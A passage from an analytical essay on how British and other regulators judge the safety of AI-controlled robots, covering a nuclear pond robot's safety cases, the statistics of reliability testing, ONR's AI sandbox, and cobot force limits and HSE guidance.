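That figure matters more to the safety case than anything Anderson and Dennis write about AI. If a collision could give somebody 500 mSv, the licensee would need much stronger protection and much better proof that it worked. The estimate depends on the fuel, the water and where people stand, all of which nuclear engineers already know how to assess. Anderson and Dennis could also compare the estimate with ONR's published levels, so they had a risk criterion and lacked only the evidence criterion.

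### A guard made of whiskers and switches

Their simpler solution, Method 1, is to surround the robot with feelers like a cat's whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The AI plays no part in this. Engineers know how switches and relays fail, and can calculate and test how often these will. Anderson and Dennis are "reasonably certain" that a licensee could use this method now.

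The drawback of this simplicity is that the robot stops at obstacles a human pilot would steer round. In a crowded pond it might stop so often that the survey takes longer than it would by remote control.

Frequent stops are also a safety problem because they wear out the switches and tempt operators to ignore or disable the guard. Anderson and Dennis therefore still want a minimal claim that the robot will not need its guard too often.

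If the robot drives at an obstacle once a week and the guard fails once in 100 demands, the guard will fail to prevent a collision about once every two years (52 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5 a year). For a dose between 2 and 20 mSv, ONR regards anything more frequent than once in ten years as unacceptable. The licensee could fit a better guard, or show that the robot drives at obstacles no more than ten times a year. Sixteen weeks of representative operation without such an incident would show the latter with 95% confidence. With a guard, the licensee must still prove something about the AI, but a short trial can cover it.

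### A robot that can steer away

Method 2 would let the robot avoid the obstacle. The camera and its image classifier still help the robot navigate, but Anderson and Dennis do not think anyone can yet make a safety claim for them. Anderson and Dennis therefore add a separate ultrasonic or laser sensor with conventional software, developed under IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics.

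The two detectors feed a one-out-of-two voting system, so the robot takes avoiding action if either reports an obstacle. If the classifier misses one obstacle in ten, the other sensor misses one in 100, and their errors are independent, both should miss the same obstacle only once in 1,000. But their errors may not be independent, since a thin cable might escape both. A cautious licensee would therefore claim a miss rate of one in 100 and take no credit for the classifier. This kind of voting also produces more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly reports an obstacle on 5% of occasions and the sensor on 1%, the robot takes avoiding action needlessly on about 6%.

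A controller made of explicit rules then decides what to do. It reads the sensors, finds the rules that apply, picks an action, carries it out and starts again. Because people wrote the rules, a program called a model checker can check whether the controller breaks a safety requirement in any situation it could face. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 situations at each step and more than a billion over three steps, which a computer can check but tests in a tank could not cover.

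In this way, the developer could prove that the controller never selects forward motion when either detector reports an obstacle. This proof is stronger evidence than any number of trials, but it covers only the controller's decisions. It does not show that a detector will register the obstacle.

The controller can also make a correct decision too late. Some model checkers can handle timing, but Anderson and Dennis knew of none that could do so on the program itself rather than a simplified model of it. They would add a timer that triggers a default safe behaviour, such as the complete stop in Method 1, if the controller reacts too slowly.

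They thought no one could build Method 2 yet. Their own checking software was an academic tool that relied on Java, and a nuclear licensee would want a programming language and operating system designed for safety-critical use. They saw this as a lack of tools, not of method, and thought Method 2 was feasible in the medium term.

### Production excellence and independent checks

The argument for the crane's depth limiter has two legs, which ONR calls production excellence and independent confidence building measures. Production excellence means showing good engineering at every step from the first specification to the commissioned system. The independent measures require somebody else to check the finished software on the hardware it will run on, and to check the programme of tests.

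The whisker guard can satisfy both legs. Its makers can follow an established standard and keep records, and an independent engineer can inspect the wiring and press the switches. The image classifier has difficulty satisfying either leg, for reasons that the consultancy Adelard set out for ONR in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026).

In good production, engineers catch mistakes by comparing the design with the requirements and the program with the design. But nobody can write a complete specification of what a fuel rack looks like in cloudy water. If they could, they would probably not need AI to find one. The training images take the place of the specification, and developers cannot trace a wrong answer back to a faulty step. Retraining the classifier to correct one error may change its behaviour on every other image, so it can introduce new errors. Good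 practice for this kind of development is also unsettled, and written guidance could soon be out of date.

An independent checker can confirm that the program running the classifier will not crash, but can mostly test the trained classifier only by giving it inputs and checking its outputs. With ordinary software, testers concentrate on boundary values because they understand how the program behaves in between. Adelard points out that a classifier can go wrong far from any boundary. Test images can also share the faults of the training images, since developers often split one collection of images into training and test sets. If every photograph came from a clean pond, the classifier may pass its test and still fail in a dirty one.

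Some classifiers give a confidence score with each answer, but Adelard found little evidence that these scores match the probability that the answer is correct, and advises operators not to rely on them. It concluded that nobody can currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software.

### How far testing can go

If nobody can analyse the classifier, the developer might hope to compensate with a very large number of trials. The calculation used for the crane's limiter gives the number needed. A machine that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n trials without a failure. For 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p, that chance must be no more than 5%. When p is small, this gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p.

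The table applies the formula to a developer who can run 20 trials a day in a test tank, at the £200 per trial assumed earlier.

| Failure rate to be shown | Trials without a failure | Time needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days | £60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months | £600,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years | £6 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 41 years | £60 million |

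If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000. Testing alone can therefore support a modest claim, but hardly ever the stronger claims that ONR expects of important safety equipment.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the developer runs its 3,000 trials over ten days, and the robot's chance of seeing a rack depends mostly on how murky the water is that day. The developer then has closer to ten trials than 3,000, and ten trials without a failure only support a failure rate below about 26%.

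The trials must also resemble the real work. Suppose a robot fails once in 10,000 attempts in clear water and once in 50 in murky water. If 1% of attempts are in murky water, it fails about once in 3,300 overall. If crane work then stirs up sediment in the pond and the share rises to 20%, it fails about once in 245, even though the robot has not changed. Trials that matched the pond's earlier conditions would no longer give the right failure rate. Participants in ONR's pilot sandbox on AI listed smaller changes that could also affect an AI system's performance, including changes in lighting and temperature and worn motors. They thought some tests normally done in the factory might have to move to the site.

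The machine itself must also stay the same. When engineers change ordinary software, they can often work out which parts are affected and retest those. But training a classifier on the same examples in a different order can noticeably change its behaviour, so Adelard expects almost any change to training to require validating the whole model again.

Finally, somebody has to notice each failure, which for many uses of AI means that a person checks each answer. At 30 seconds an image, checking 30,000 images takes 250 hours, which a developer could manage. Checking 300,000 takes 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

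Simulation is cheaper and is good at finding faults. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper from the research programme RAIN (Robotics and AI for Nuclear), cites a study in which engineers found 33 bugs during a robot's field test and could reproduce all but one in a fairly crude simulation. But a simulator alone can't measure how often the robot will fail, because that depends on how often each difficult situation comes up in the real pond, and the developer has to supply those frequencies.

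### Limiting what the AI can do

Matt Luckcuck and his co-authors, who included ONR staff, wrote the RAIN white paper for developers who had no standard to follow. They recommended combining simulation and physical trials with mathematical proof, so that each makes up for what the others miss. Most of their advice is about designing the system so that less depends on the parts nobody can fully check.

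The paper advises against connecting a classifier directly to a robot's motors. A "governor", a simpler component that engineers can analyse, should sit between the two and stop any unsafe action. The developer should define each task in detail, including how it might fail and how the robot should recover. The robot should at first work inside the site's existing physical barriers, and operators should be able to take over by remote control. The paper also advises against systems that keep learning after deployment, unless absolutely necessary.

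RAIN also suggests that when a robot takes over a person's job, the developer might look for a standard in how that person does it safely. The developer should begin by studying this, and show that the robot can copy it before adding anything cleverer. The developer can hand over one task at a time, or start with software that only advises the operator. Records from a remote-controlled robot can later be used to check the autonomous one.

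Engineers have tried similar ideas on gloveboxes, sealed containers in which technicians handle radioactive material through gloves fitted into the wall. The government news story *RrOBO* reports that Sellafield has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes, some up to 60 years old and containing sharp objects or contaminated pipes. It also reports that a team there has operated a robotic arm inside an active glovebox.

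Adding AI to such an arm raises the same questions as the pond robot. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues (2024) made a safety case for the initial design of a robotic glovebox that would help prepare and process nuclear material. They used SACE, a method set out in the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*. It provides reusable patterns for the argument and a process for working on safety during design. A developer using it can find parts of the argument that lack evidence before the robot is finished. SACE gives the case a structure, but whoever judges the case must still decide how much evidence is enough.

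Burroughes and colleagues offered their case to ONR's pilot sandbox, where regulators, nuclear companies and researchers considered a robotic glovebox as one of two examples. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* reports that participants did not think it possible at the time to put a reliability figure on the AI component, and worried that trying to do so would encourage the wrong behaviour. This is a problem for the view that regulators should state criteria in advance, because if ONR had published a required failure rate for AI components, developers would have known the target but had no honest way to show that they had met it.

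The group's main answer was to strengthen the box. If the box can withstand the hardest push the arm could give in any fault, the AI cannot break it, whatever it commands the arm to do. For example, walls that withstand 1,500 newtons would leave a comfortable margin if the arm could push with at most 500. The engineers would also have to allow for tools, because a sharp one concentrates the force on a small area. The group also discussed using a weaker arm, or a layout that kept the walls out of its reach. All of these options rest on claims about steel and motors, which engineers can prove by accepted methods.

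The participants wanted the developer to lock the AI's algorithms before use and control any later changes. They said that if the AI failed, the machine should put itself in a safe state to give the operator time to think. They also suggested that the licensee might check what comes out of the glovebox instead of proving that every movement inside was correct. However, they found a possible gap in good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI systems in service.

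Researchers have since applied some of this thinking to a robot arm whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning. According to the University of York, the team listed what the arm is supposed to do, worked out how each function could fail, and graded the failures by severity. Such an analysis is possible even when nobody can explain the controller's behaviour, because it starts from what the arm might do.

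### The grading scheme and the uses it leaves out

ONR has twice paid Adelard to study the wider problem. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) examined how well existing nuclear regulation suits AI and proposed a programme of research. Adelard updated the programme in *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which also suggests a way to grade proposed uses of AI.

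Part of the grading concerns autonomy. Adelard rates the risk as low if the AI only gives information or advice, medium if it has limited control, such as over a single valve, and high if it can plan and carry out complex sequences of actions by itself. These ratings are relative, so a low rating doesn't mean the AI is safe. Bad advice to the operators of a critical plant could still be very dangerous.

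The other part combines the consequences of a failure with how easily people or conventional monitors would notice it.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures hard to detect | Low | Medium | High |

An answer that is plausible but wrong counts as hard to detect. Adelard left how often the AI fails out of its scheme for grading risk, because it thought this might be too hard to determine. The omission is striking, since risk normally includes likelihood as well as consequence, but it is consistent with what the sandbox participants had said about reliability figures.

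The pond robot scores high for autonomy because it plans its own route, but the other table rates the risk as low if a collision has only a minor effect and the whiskers detect it. The route map does not give a rule for combining the two ratings. Adelard's companion report says that full autonomy may be acceptable where something outside the AI limits what it can do, such as for a robot in an enclosed space. A guarded robot in a pond seems to qualify. But Adelard also recommends developing methods for advice and limited control before tackling full autonomy, so the robot's makers might have to wait.

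Adelard wants the industry to begin with uses that have almost no effect on safety, such as predicting when a part needs maintenance. The industry would then move to uses that a guard or monitor can keep within safe limits, then to uses that are harder to monitor but have tolerable consequences, and finally to safety-critical uses. Adelard considers current ways of assuring safety immature for safety-critical uses, and thinks some of these uses may not be feasible at all. A licensee might restrict the AI so tightly to make it safe that it loses any advantage over conventional equipment.

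Progress has been slow. The route map allows one or two years for its first phase, finding the gaps and challenges. In 2026, five years after the route map's original version, Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in that phase. The proposed work still includes considering whether more detailed use of claims, arguments and evidence, along with tests of particular properties, could replace ONR's two legs.

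In September 2024 ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which gives useful advice on developing and running AI systems but leaves open how reliable they have to be. The paper sorts uses of AI by their autonomy and the significance of a failure, and Adelard based its own grading on this. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the three regulators recommended continuous monitoring, a modular approach, sound data and clear documentation. They also warned about relying on human supervisors, who may second-guess a good system or trust it so much that they stop checking it.

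### Where developers found their criteria

These engineers all had a target in effect, because they narrowed the job until the remaining safety claims were ones with an established standard of proof. The pond robot stays in one pond, where a collision does limited harm. Its safety depends on switches or conventional sensors, and the glovebox's safety depends on the strength of a wall. A licensee can use standards written for older machines for equipment like this.

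Human performance is the most promising substitute for a stated target for the AI itself. In the sandbox's other example, inspecting plant for defects, human inspectors supported by modelling had about a 90% chance of detecting a defect. A developer could show with 95% confidence that its software is at least as good if the software found all of 29 typical defects (0.9^29 ≈ 0.05). Similarly, if a licensee's records showed that people steering a remote-controlled boat touched something once in 500 passes, 1,500 representative passes without contact would support a claim that the autonomous robot does no worse. Both tests are short enough to be practical because people are not very reliable at these jobs.

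Comparisons with human performance have limits, though. Software that finds as many defects as an inspector may miss different ones, including some that any inspector would see. A licensee may have no records of how often its operators bump into things. Matching a person is also not good enough where other protection already makes the whole system much safer than an unaided person.

A developer can probably assemble enough evidence without a new statement from ONR if a guard can keep the robot safe. Anderson and Dennis's case makes this plausible, although only an inspector's decision on a real robot could confirm it. If an AI's use is safety-critical and nothing else can catch its mistakes, a published target would not be enough, because developers have no accepted way to show they have met it.

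A statement from the regulator might help Method 2 most. Its developers think the method is sound, but somebody has to pay to turn academic software into a tool fit for a nuclear site. A company has little reason to do that until it knows whether ONR would accept the tool's proofs.

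## Does the regulator's silence keep robots out of workplaces?

A regulator can keep a robot out of use without rejecting it, because a licensee that expects rejection may never submit a safety case. Suppose a licensee must spend £1 million on the safety case for a robot that would save it £1.5 million if ONR accepts the case. If the licensee thinks ONR is as likely to reject the case as to accept it, it expects to lose £250,000 (0.5 × £1.5 million − £1 million), so it drops the idea and ONR never hears about it. If the real chance of rejection was only 20%, the licensee has given up a project worth £200,000 on average.

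Complaints that regulators hold robots back often mix up real refusals, fear of refusal, and causes that have little to do with regulation, such as cost or a lack of skilled staff. Each needs a different remedy. A regulator that turns down good robots has to change its standards. If firms are wrongly afraid of refusal, clear guidance or an early conversation with the regulator may be enough. None of these would help a firm that can't afford the robot or has nobody to program it.

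### The stand-off on nuclear sites

On 12 April 2019, nuclear operators, suppliers and researchers met six people from ONR in Manchester to discuss what was hindering the use of autonomous robots. *Workshop Report* (Luckcuck, 2019) describes four machines that the operators were using or developing.

| Operator | Robot | What it could do by itself | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Atomic Energy Authority | Pair of arms that copy an operator's movements, for maintaining a fusion reactor while it is off | Return to a "home" position | The operator stays outside the reactor |
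| National Nuclear Laboratory | Arm with a laser, for cutting experiments on radioactive material | Plan the cut between two points the operator picks | Interlocks keep people out, and the laser fires only towards a reinforced plate |
| Sellafield Ltd | Arm with a laser, for cutting up contaminated waste | Plan a cut from a scan and carry it out | Nobody may enter, and a "fuse curtain" removes the power if the laser strays |
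| Atomic Weapons Establishment | Remote-controlled arm in a glovebox | Nothing | Controls on access to the glovebox |

All of these protections work by keeping people away or by physically limiting what the machine can do. Luckcuck found that most operators made no safety claims for software and assumed it would fail. This is sensible for a single project, and Anderson and Dennis preferred whiskers and switches for much the same reason. But if every operator does this, nobody gathers evidence about how to prove software safe, and good practice never develops.

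ONR was not demanding this, since its own crane example took credit for a programmable limiter. The operators were stricter than their regulator.

Some people at the workshop believed that operators did not want autonomy and that ONR would not readily permit it. Luckcuck called this a "stand-off" and thought it had stalled even partly autonomous robots in the nuclear industry until shortly before the workshop. These beliefs could stall the robots even if both were false. A supplier that expects no customers will not develop a product, and an operator that expects a refusal will not apply for permission. ONR then has no applications to decide, so it cannot show that it would have approved one.

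The report is better evidence that people held these beliefs than that the beliefs caused the delay, because it summarises one day of discussion and does not name a robot that ONR turned down. The participants also had other worries. Staff who feared for their jobs might give the developer an incomplete account of how they do their work. Old buildings might need expensive changes before a robot could work in them. If a robot broke down, people might have to recover it from the dangerous area it was meant to keep them out of.

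Seven years later, ONR still found few examples of AI in use at nuclear installations anywhere in the world. Some countries have far more prescriptive nuclear regulators than Britain, so Britain's practice of not stating acceptance criteria in advance can't be the only reason.

### Robots without fences

Ordinary factories are a better test, because they have many more robots and one kind, the collaborative robot or cobot, has already become routine. Factories traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences, but cobots work beside people without them. *Be on guard for cobot safety* (Robinson, 2023) lists four ways to make this safe. The robot can stop when somebody enters its area, move only while a person guides it by hand, keep a set distance from people, or limit the force of its contact with them.

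If a robot is allowed to make contact with people, somebody has to decide how hard it may hit them. The 1974 Act gives no figure. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, required users to keep the force within limits set by a risk assessment, so a small manufacturer would have had to work out for itself how hard a blow to the chest was acceptable.

Germany's statutory accident insurers, which pay for and try to prevent workplace injuries, produced the missing numbers. Their research institute, BGIA (2009), took a first set from a survey of the literature on injuries and called them "orientation values" that later research might change. The insurers then commissioned a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 100 volunteers at 29 points on the body and recorded when the pressure became painful. For forces, the insurers relied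 on a review of 180 publications and chose limits meant to prevent even minor injuries. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the insurers' umbrella body, gives the resulting values, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 technical specification for cobots.

The table compares the two sets for a body part that the robot clamps and holds. Forces are in newtons (N), and 140 N is roughly the weight of a 14 kg object.

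| Part of the body | Force, BGIA | Force, ISO/TS 15066 | Pressure, BGIA | Pressure, ISO/TS 15066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 20 N/cm² | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 140 N | 45 N/cm² | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Hand and fingers | 135 N | 140 N | 60 N/cm² | 190–300 N/cm² |

The force limits hardly changed, but most of the pressure limits at least tripled once somebody had measured them. The early pressure limits were wrong, or at least very cautious, and people who want regulators to stay silent often worry about such errors. Some robots probably ran more slowly than they needed to for a few years as a result, but their makers had limits to design to.

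The limits double for a brief knock, where the person can move away, but stay the same for the skull and face. Designers should in any case keep the robot away from people's heads.

A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit, because a small contact area concentrates the force. The pressure limit for the palm is 260 N/cm². If a corner of the gripper touches the palm over 0.1 cm², the robot reaches that limit at 26 N, less than a fifth of the permitted force. A padded gripper spreads the load, so the robot reaches the force limit first.

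The pressure limits also involve a judgement about how much discomfort is tolerable. Each limit is the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three-quarters of them felt pain at or below that pressure. A limit intended to prevent all discomfort would be much lower.

### How a tester checks the limits

To check a cobot, a tester fixes a measuring device where a person's hand or chest might be and lets the robot run into it. The device contains a spring about as stiff as that part of the body. DGUV gives the stiffness as 75 N per millimetre for a hand and 25 for a chest. The device measures the force at least 1,000 times a second, and also the pressure at each point of contact. If either is too high, the engineer lowers the robot's force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high, the engineer adds padding or changes the shape of the tool.

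The spring figures show why cobots are slow. The force limit for a hand trapped against a table is briefly 280 N, twice the steady limit. At 75 N per millimetre, the force reaches 280 N after 3.7 mm. A robot moving at 250 mm a second would cover that distance in 15 milliseconds if it did not brake, so it has to detect the hand and stop almost at once, or move more slowly to begin with.

The limits are the risk criterion and the test is the evidence criterion, and together they make up a complete acceptance criterion for this one hazard. American standards writers published a test method in 2018, which Robotics 24/7's *RIA Standards Committee releases all-new methods and metrics for collaborative robot testing* described as new to the industry. ISO published an international method in 2023, *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures*. The industry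 therefore had the limits for some years before it had an agreed international way to test against them.

This worked because the injury does not depend on why the robot moved. The test would therefore work equally well for a robot controlled by AI, as long as a conventional safety system enforces the force and speed limits. It is the same solution as the strong walls of the nuclear glovebox. The test doesn't help with harm unrelated to contact force, such as when a robot picks up the wrong chemical.

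In 2012, HSE published *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots* (RR906), a research report on the evidence behind the force limits in a draft of the specification and whether the draft would protect people well enough. HSE said the report did not necessarily reflect its policy. According to Robinson, the report found that the draft took too little account of how people behave around robots and how fast people themselves move. The limits also did not account for how often injuries would happen.

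That last omission matters a great deal under British law, because meeting the limits satisfies only part of the employer's ALARP duty. A cobot that bumps a worker's arm 50 times a shift, or 11,000 times over 220 shifts, could pass the same test as one that does so once a year. If a £200 sensor would prevent most of those bumps, the employer probably has to fit it, however gentle each bump is.

### Standards that look like law

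ISO's 2016 specification, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, noted that its force limits would probably change in future editions. *ISO/TS 15066, Robots and robotic devices*, a guide for machine builders, pointed out that the limits appeared in an informative, non-binding annex. The guide also warned readers to take great care over the specification's advice to prevent contact with the head whenever "reasonably practicable", wording borrowed from the general duty that the specification was written to spell out in detail.

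The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 brought the specification's requirements for cobots into the main standard, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia from the European Union's workplace safety agency. It also added cybersecurity requirements, The Robot Report noted, which makes sense because an intruder could raise a robot's force limit by changing a setting. DGUV has kept testing the figures. Its *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that researchers have now measured sharp and blunt impacts directly, so they can check the allowance for brief knocks, which had come from the literature. They have sent the results to the standards committees for the next revision.

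In Britain, these standards are good practice, not law. But in *Navigating cobot safety regulation changes*, Androsiuk told users that a cobot that did not meet the new standard would also breach PUWER, the regulations on equipment at work, which is stricter than the legal position. Androsiuk works for the firm that advises customers of the robot maker FANUC on cobot safety, so an employer could easily believe him. Some employers may therefore come to fear the law for reasons that have very little to do with HSE.

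### What HSE has promised

HSE does not license robots, so an employer can install a cobot without asking anybody. HSE usually gets involved only if an inspector visits or somebody gets hurt. Inspectors can then order changes or ban the machine, and HSE can prosecute. A refusal therefore comes after the employer has paid for the machine. The employer also bears the burden of proof in court, which is a good reason to be nervous about a machine that nobody else in the area has bought.

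HSE acknowledged the effect of this nervousness on 10 June 2026. In *Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry guidance* (2026), its chief scientific adviser, Andrew Curran, said that health and safety law was no barrier to cobots but that "there is a fear of non-compliance, which is limiting adoption". HSE would therefore write guidance with Automate UK, the industry's trade association, and the Manufacturing Technology Centre, a research organisation. Its government partner is the Regulatory Innovation Office, which British Safety Council's *HSE and RIO join forces at London Tech Week* says was set up in 2024 to speed up regulatory decisions.

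The robot industry agreed with HSE that the law isn't the problem. HSE may have been defending itself, but the industry has no reason to protect it. Oliver Selby, who chairs Automate UK's robotics group, told Automation Magazine that members found the current rules sufficient. He said the standards and the machinery legislation already contained the relevant information, but few users knew about it.

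Researchers at Loughborough were less satisfied. In the Smart Cobotics Centre's *The application of collaborative robots in manufacturing*, they asked the government to clarify how existing law applies to cobots and who is liable for harm, and they wanted more resources for regulators. These views can be reconciled. An experienced robot supplier may find the law clear enough when a bakery buying its first cobot does not, and the Loughborough researchers were also thinking about smarter machines than most suppliers now sell.

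The guidance is taking longer than the announcement suggested. HSE said in June that the first stage would launch that summer and deliver "regulatory clarity". The contract notice, HSE's *The Provision of Guidance for the Safe Deployment and Use of Collaborative Robots* (2026), came out on 21 August and describes a practical, manufacturer-neutral document for small and medium-sized firms. According to HSE's contract data (2026), the two partners' work runs from 7 September 2026 to 31 March 2027, for £14,450 and £13,650 before tax, with an option to extend it by a year. Employers will probably have to wait until 2027 for the finished text.

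HSE has promised to combine good practice from industry with its own expertise in its cobot guidance, but it has not promised to accept every cobot that follows that guidance. In its guidance, HSE usually tells employers that following it is not compulsory, but that those who do will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. If the cobot guidance includes this statement alongside actual limits and tests, a small firm will have something very close to a published acceptance criterion. If it only lists the standards that apply, it will raise awareness but leave the firm to decide what is enough.

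Other regulators with similar laws have gone further, so goal-setting law evidently does not prevent a regulator from being specific. In Australia, where the main duty also depends on what is reasonably practicable, the New South Wales regulator, SafeWork NSW, has published *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation*, which sets minimum safety requirements for each way that people and cobots work together.

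HSE and its partners have left the hardest part, robots with built-in AI, for a second stage. HSE can draw on nearly two decades of German research for ordinary cobots, but it has nothing comparable for robots whose software decides what to pick up. Automation Magazine reported that the Regulatory Innovation Office planned to hold discussions in the summer of 2026 on whether synthetic testing could help.

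### The American version

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also has no specific rule for robots. Employers have a general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Older, more prescriptive OSHA rules also apply, such as those on guarding machinery and cutting the power before maintenance. For the details of robot safety, employers look to R15.06, a consensus standard from the robotics industry's trade body, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3).

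The technical content is largely the same as in Europe. According to A3, the 2025 edition is the American adoption of ISO 10218 and includes the material from ISO/TS 15066. It no longer treats a "collaborative robot" as a type of machine. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) says it focuses on the application instead, which is sensible because an otherwise safe arm can become dangerous when fitted with a knife. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported in January that A3 had added a third part on the day-to-day use of robots, which previously had less formal guidance.

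The burden of proof differs between America and Britain, however. To enforce the general duty, OSHA has to prove that there was a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A consensus standard helps OSHA to prove this, because it shows that the industry knew about the danger and what to do about it. In Britain the burden falls on the employer. Uncertainty about what counts as enough should therefore worry a British employer more than an American one, even if both buy the same robot and test it to the same limits.

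The American system is now in the same position with humanoid robots as it was with cobots 20 years ago. Cutting the power is the usual way to make a robot safe, but it may cause an injury with a humanoid, which can fall on somebody when it loses power. In November 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which does research but does not make rules, asked the public eight questions, including which hazards to workers matter most. *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) noted that the institute did not propose any new rules or policies.

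### How much of the shortfall fear could explain

Britain ranks 24th in the world for industrial robots per worker, with half the European Union average, according to figures in Automation Magazine. The industry estimates that 15–20% of customers' enquiries about automation stall purely because of uncertainty about safety.

Suppose that 18 of every 100 enquiries stall for this reason and that 30 of the other 82 lead to a sale. If good guidance kept all 18 from stalling, and they led to sales at the same rate as the rest, sales would rise by about seven, or 22%. Across the industry's whole range, the increase would be between 18% and 25%. Automate UK expects cobot adoption to grow by 25% by the end of 2027, which is at the top of that range. But Britain would have to double its number of robots per worker to reach the European average. Even on the industry's figures, uncertainty about safety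 among people who enquire accounts for only about a quarter of the gap.

The comparison with Europe also counts against blaming the regulator's silence. British and European factories use the same robot standards, with the same force limits. If missing criteria were the main obstacle, they should hold back German factories too. Differences in what countries make are a more obvious explanation, since car factories use many robots.

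The government seems to think that much of the problem has other causes. In October 2026 it announced £40 million for regional hubs that will give firms advice and let them try robots out. *Brits to benefit from faster recovery from surgeries and better harvests* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) says some companies are unsure how robots would benefit them or how to adopt them. One of the hubs' directors did mention regulation, but alongside technical, commercial and workforce problems. The Loughborough researchers likewise blame technical and other barriers for keeping many of the newest cobots in the laboratory.

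The lack of specific criteria hasn't kept AI out of British workplaces. HSE has collected about 250 cases of firms developing or using it, and Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* lists the control of robots and autonomous vehicles among them. These cases can't show how many other firms held back, though.

The estimate of stalled enquiries has a similar weakness. It could be too high, because it comes from companies that sell robots and would like the government to help them sell more, or too low, because it leaves out firms too worried to enquire. Customers also may not give their real reasons. Suppose a cobot costs £60,000 and would save a bakery £8,000 a year. It would take seven and a half years to pay for itself, but the owner may find it easier to tell the salesman that she is worried about safety. Reported worries like hers can't show whether HSE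 would have objected, or whether the bakery would have bought the robot if HSE had promised not to.

Suppliers could test this by recording why enquiries stall for a year before HSE's guidance appears and a year afterwards, both for cobots and for fenced robots, which the guidance won't cover. If the share of cobot enquiries stalling over safety worries fell from 18% to 8%, the share for fenced robots stayed level, and cobot sales then rose, that would be good evidence that these worries had been keeping robots out. If the worries fell but sales did not rise, most of the customers who cited safety probably had another reason for not buying.

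## Can regulators advise early without binding themselves?

A licensee that fears rejection could ask ONR about its robot before spending £1 million on a safety case. But ONR can't easily give a good answer that early. If an inspector says yes firmly enough for the licensee to rely on it, ONR will be reluctant to say no later, even if the trials go badly. If the inspector says only that the idea is interesting and that a colleague will decide, the licensee may have learned nothing it can use.

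ONR described this problem in June 2025, when it applied for government money for an AI sandbox. According to its proposal, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), uncertainty about the regulator's response was stifling new technology because of project risk, not because of safety or security. ONR wanted to explore whether it could reduce this uncertainty "without undermining the independent assessment of the safety case".

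Advice that binds nobody can still be valuable. For the robot that would save its licensee £1.5 million, the £1 million is worth spending if the chance of acceptance is more than two in three. If a day of discussion with inspectors raises the licensee's estimate of that chance from 50% to 75%, the expected result goes from a loss of £250,000 to a gain of £125,000, although ONR has promised nothing. A warning that the robot will probably fail is also useful, because the licensee can change the design or drop it before spending most of the money.

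### The 2023 sandbox

One answer is the regulatory sandbox, which ONR's *Innovation pathways* places "outside normal regulatory interactions". ONR ran its first sandbox with the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges. A government grant of £170,950 funded it, according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023), and a nuclear industry forum paid Adelard to help.

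A panel of experts from industry and universities had already scored possible uses of AI and chosen two. The participants first wrote a short problem statement for each, describing what the AI would do, why that would help and what obstacles it faced. They soon had to rewrite both. The plant data example started as a broad plan to use AI to support claims about the strength of a plant's structures, including how long they would last. Predicting lifetimes proved too difficult to include, so it was moved to a separate workshop, and the sandbox covered the narrower task of helping engineers decide which parts to inspect for defects.

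The robotic glovebox had the opposite problem, because using AI to improve an arm's movements was too vague and too simple to teach anyone much. The new version covered two modes. In one, a person moved the arms by remote control and the AI resisted dangerous movements. In the other, the robot did the whole job alone while a person watched from a distance.

Adelard then wrote the outline of a mock safety case. It broke the top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound, into smaller claims about the AI. At a "sprint" workshop, participants used this outline to map the benefits, the difficulties and the likely evidence, and picked four topics for each application. Smaller groups discussed these topics in "deep dives", asking what evidence each part of the case would need, whether anyone could get it, and whether any problem would stop the system from being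 used under current regulation. Groups of about 15 people worked well.

The organisers originally planned three increasingly detailed workshops, modelled on how ONR assesses reactor designs. After consulting the expert panel, they realised that they might then find serious problems only near the end, so they added the sprint. Serious problems can also emerge late in a formal safety case, where they are much more expensive.

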